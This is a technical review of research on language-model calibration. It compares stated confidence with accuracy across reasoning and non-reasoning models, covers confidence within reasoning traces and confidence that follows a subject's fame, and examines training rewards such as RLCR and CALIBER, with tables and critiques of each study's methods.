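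LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions without changing the subject. In one question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has reached 25, then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. Average confidence that the guess was within one year was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

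The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. This comparison appears to cover only LifeEval, and it is not strong evidence that reasoning helps.

The life tables are public, and some models seem to have memorised them. A judge model found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. It found almost none in the responses from the other two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

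The two Claude models, however, probably weren't using extended thinking. Michael and colleagues ran every model except o3 at a temperature of 0, and Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, notes that Claude's extended thinking requires a temperature of 1. The logic scores are further evidence, because the Claude models got 42% and 45% right, while the other three reasoning models got at least 95%.

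The good LifeEval results that show no signs of memorisation therefore come from models that wrote only a short explanation. On these responses, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better at this task whether or not they write a long trace.

### Evidence that reasoning hurts

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can commit a model to its first hypothesis, because the text that follows becomes increasingly consistent with it. If stated confidence reflects that consistency, it rises with the length of the trace. When the hypothesis is wrong, the model then becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

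The conclusion follows from the account's assumptions, under which the trace can never change the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real traces sometimes change it.

They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, with 47 questions that invite a particular mistake. One describes a frog that climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slips back 2 metres each night. The frog gets out on day 8, but dividing the wall's height by the net daily gain of 1 metre gives the wrong answer, day 10. The prompt asked for one of four levels of reasoning: none, a few sentences, structured steps, or a full exploration of several approaches.

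In the table, mean confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| A few sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Structured steps | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

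The ECE column cannot be right. ECE averages the size of the gap in each bin, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap. Since the overall gap is 49.3 points, ECE must be at least 0.493. The paper's main claim, that calibration is worst after a little reasoning, relies on this column.

Contrary to the lock-in account, reasoning halved the overconfidence, because accuracy rose by 28 points while confidence was already close to its maximum. Only the change from a few sentences of reasoning to structured steps fits the account, since accuracy fell by eight points and confidence rose slightly. With 40 to 50 usable answers at each level of reasoning, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

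Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge most of the other weaknesses. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and a model may be less likely to give a clear number when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident. They ran the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning. They describe the results as preliminary and directional, but the ECE problem makes even that description too strong.

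### How far the results really conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from grouping reasoning models with ordinary models that write out steps only when prompted. Llama 3.1 8B is of the second kind. Yoon and colleagues tested both kinds by cutting traces off at every tenth of their length and asking for a confidence each time. Calibration improved steadily along the reasoning models' traces. It showed no consistent improvement along the ordinary models' traces, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

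Cheng and colleagues' earlier results also fit this, since step-by-step prompting usually lowered the AUROC of stated confidence and three of their four models were ordinary. A short explanation that leads directly to an answer probably does little to improve stated confidence and may worsen it, while a trace in which the model tests other answers usually improves it.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with the number of parameters, and most of their evidence comes from models four times as large as Llama 3.1 8B. None of these studies varied both size and the amount of reasoning on the same questions, so the contribution of size is unknown.

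Task difficulty affects ECE more mechanically. If a model states 98% whatever the question, its ECE is roughly its error rate minus two points. It will look badly calibrated on trap questions and very well calibrated on easy ones, even though it states confidence the same way on both. Comparing ECE values from different question sets is therefore a poor way to tell whether reasoning helps. AUROC is a better measure here because this model would score 0.5 on any set.

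### Confidence stated during the trace

If a model states its confidence after every step, this could reveal an error before it spreads. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on mathematics problems with four open models that had no special training for reasoning. After each step, the model gave its confidence as a percentage, once for that step and once for everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace.

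Theron started with 15,200 traces and kept those for problems that a model solved in between 15% and 85% of its attempts, so the errors came from problems the model was able to solve. This left 2,017 traces with an error. The models' confidence at the first error averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in fewer than 2% of the other models' errors.

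The models' stated confidence in a whole trace was also inconsistent with their stated confidence in its individual steps. Five steps at 95% each, for example, imply only 77% confidence that all five are correct. At the first error, Qwen2.5's confidence in the whole trace was about nine points higher than its step confidences implied.

In a second experiment, Theron cut the trace just after the faulty step, replaced the model's stated confidence percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron also made this edit to sound traces to measure the harm from a false alarm. The AUROC column compares steps at the same position in different traces.

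| Model | AUROC of confidence in the trace so far | Errors corrected, 95% → 10% | Sound traces that stayed right, 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.537 | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.561 | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.525 | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.500 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

Stated confidence hardly distinguished sound steps from faulty ones. A rule that ignored confidence and trusted later steps less would score about 0.7 over whole traces, because every step after the first error counts as off track.

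Yet every model corrected more errors when its confidence was written as "10%", even though the number didn't indicate what was wrong. When also instructed to re-examine the work whenever confidence fell below 50%, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 corrected about 38% of errors. This resembles Tsui's finding that the word "Wait" prompts corrections that models otherwise don't start.

Inserting doubt in the wrong place lowers accuracy, so the method needs a separate way to decide when to insert it. For Llama, a correct alarm raised the chance of a right answer by 10.2 points, and a false alarm lowered it by 13.0 points. The alarms therefore have to be correct more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of the time to improve accuracy overall. This break-even point ranged from 36% for Qwen2.5 to 67% for Mistral.

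Phi-4's figures come from only 25 problems, and the largest model has under 15 billion parameters. Theron also didn't ask the models to judge the same steps in a fresh session. GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims when tested that way in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these models might be able to identify more of their errors than the percentages suggest. The result should not be extended to reasoning models, which often express uncertainty without being prompted.

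### Confidence that follows fame

Stated confidence can also depend on the wrong feature of a question. Jeripity Venkata gave models 200 trivia questions, half about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. The models reasoned, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

The table shows how closely the ratings followed the subject's fame and the correctness of the answer the model gave before it received any document.

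| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.20 | 0.10 |

High confidence ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama partly reflected the subject's fame. Claude's ratings followed fame and knowledge about equally. Thinking made almost no difference in the two models that offered it, so confidence did not follow knowledge more closely with a longer trace here.

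The two columns are not strictly comparable. Fame is a number, and the study uses a rank correlation for it, but knowing the fact is a yes-or-no variable, which limits how high its correlation can go. Comparing models is therefore more informative than comparing the two columns within a row. The scale was also too coarse for some models, since Gemini gave the top rating 91% of the time.

Among obscure subjects alone, the remaining differences in fame did not predict the models' confidence. Whether a model knew the fact predicted its confidence only weakly, with a correlation of 0.13, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

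Confidence ratings are harder to interpret when the model is given a document, because a rating may reflect trust in the document instead of memory. In one question about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, the false document described him as a politician. Claude leaned towards the false answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another, but both times it recited the same facts about comets and guitar teaching and rated its confidence 4 out of 5.

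### Rewarding honest confidence

Prompting can only draw on what a model learned in training, and the usual training does not reward it for stating its confidence accurately. A reward based only on whether the answer is right favours guessing over "I don't know", as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A guess also earns the same reward whether the model calls it certain or doubtful.

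Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

Here is what it pays for a guess with a 40% chance of being right.

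| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average, if right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating 40% confidence. In general, the highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², which the model gets by stating a confidence of p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

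A scoring rule can reward honest confidence and still favor a deliberately wrong answer over a real attempt. Under a logarithmic penalty, for example, a right answer stated with confidence q would score 1 + ln q, and a wrong one would score ln(1 − q). An answer with an even chance of being right would then score at best −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

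RLCR does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns an average reward of 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence, slightly more than it would earn by saying "I don't know". So the model keeps guessing, and the user has to decide which guesses to ignore.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The right half of the table averages results on six unrelated question sets.

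| Training or confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
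| Same model, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other sets, it was wrong on 46% and had an ECE of 0.46. The match between error rate and ECE, together with an AUROC of 0.50, means that the model stated almost 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it answered more questions correctly.

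RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward. On the unrelated datasets, ECE was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of the ordinary reward.

The improvement in ranking is less clear. On HotpotQA, the token probability of the ordinary model's answer had a higher AUROC (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence (0.69). Damani and colleagues describe that baseline as poor, but only its calibration was poor, and rescaling might have fixed much of that. On the unrelated datasets, RLCR ranked answers best.

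These results also help explain why models that are all called "reasoning models" differ in the confidence they state. The overconfident model here started as a pretrained model and was then trained only with right-or-wrong rewards. The distilled model that Yoon and colleagues examined learned by imitating traces that often expressed doubt.

### Confidence before and after thinking

A model can state its confidence before it starts thinking or after it has answered. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these are estimates of different things. The best possible estimate beforehand is the share of attempts at the question that would succeed, while the best possible estimate afterwards is the probability that the particular answer is right, given the trace that produced it.

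The training method sets separate targets for the confidence the model states before thinking and after answering. If the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right six times, the target for its confidence before thinking is 0.75 in all eight attempts. The target for its confidence after answering is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The model gains reward for a right answer and loses reward for the squared distance from each target.

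When Finlay and colleagues trained both estimates from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values. The algorithm learns only from differences in reward between attempts, and the early target produces little difference because it is the same for all eight attempts. They therefore trained the early estimate by itself first.

They compared the method with their own version of RLCR and with simplified versions of three other methods, on a 7B and a 30B model trained on mathematics. The table gives ECE, with AUROC in brackets, for the confidence the models stated after answering.

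| Questions | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 (0.75) | 0.028 (0.81) | 0.029 (0.81) | 0.022 (0.80) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.149 (0.60) | 0.093 (0.59) | 0.130 (0.62) | 0.025 (0.73) |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 (0.81) | 0.082 (0.81) | 0.144 (0.81) | 0.111 (0.86) |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 (0.66) | 0.296 (0.67) | 0.437 (0.67) | 0.399 (0.67) |

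CALIBER had the lower ECE in every row, but AUROC often barely changed. For the 7B model in particular, it mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy on mathematics was about one to two points lower than that of a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

Both methods were far better than that reward alone. With only that reward, the 30B model got 5% of SimpleQA questions right and had an ECE of 0.942, so its stated confidence was about 99%.

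Another simplified method, which asked the model for its confidence only before thinking, had a low ECE but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, the 30B model reached an ECE of 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.51. It was right 82.8% of the time and seems to have stated a confidence close to that for every problem.

The mathematics scores are probably slightly too high for all the methods, because Finlay and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run using the same problems they report scores on. They did not use the other three sets to make that choice.

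They also swapped the two targets to test whether matching each one to its position matters. On the three unfamiliar sets, the swapped version always had a higher ECE. On mathematics, the 30B model did much worse with swapped targets (0.087 against 0.022), but the 7B model did slightly better (0.024 against 0.028). The 30B comparison may not be entirely fair because, as described, the swapped version spent 400 of its 500 training steps on the first stage, whereas the 30B CALIBER model spent 100.

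The difference between the two estimates shows how much thinking changed the model's stated confidence. For the 7B model on the unfamiliar sets, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction, but the estimate from before thinking already accounted for most of the final number.
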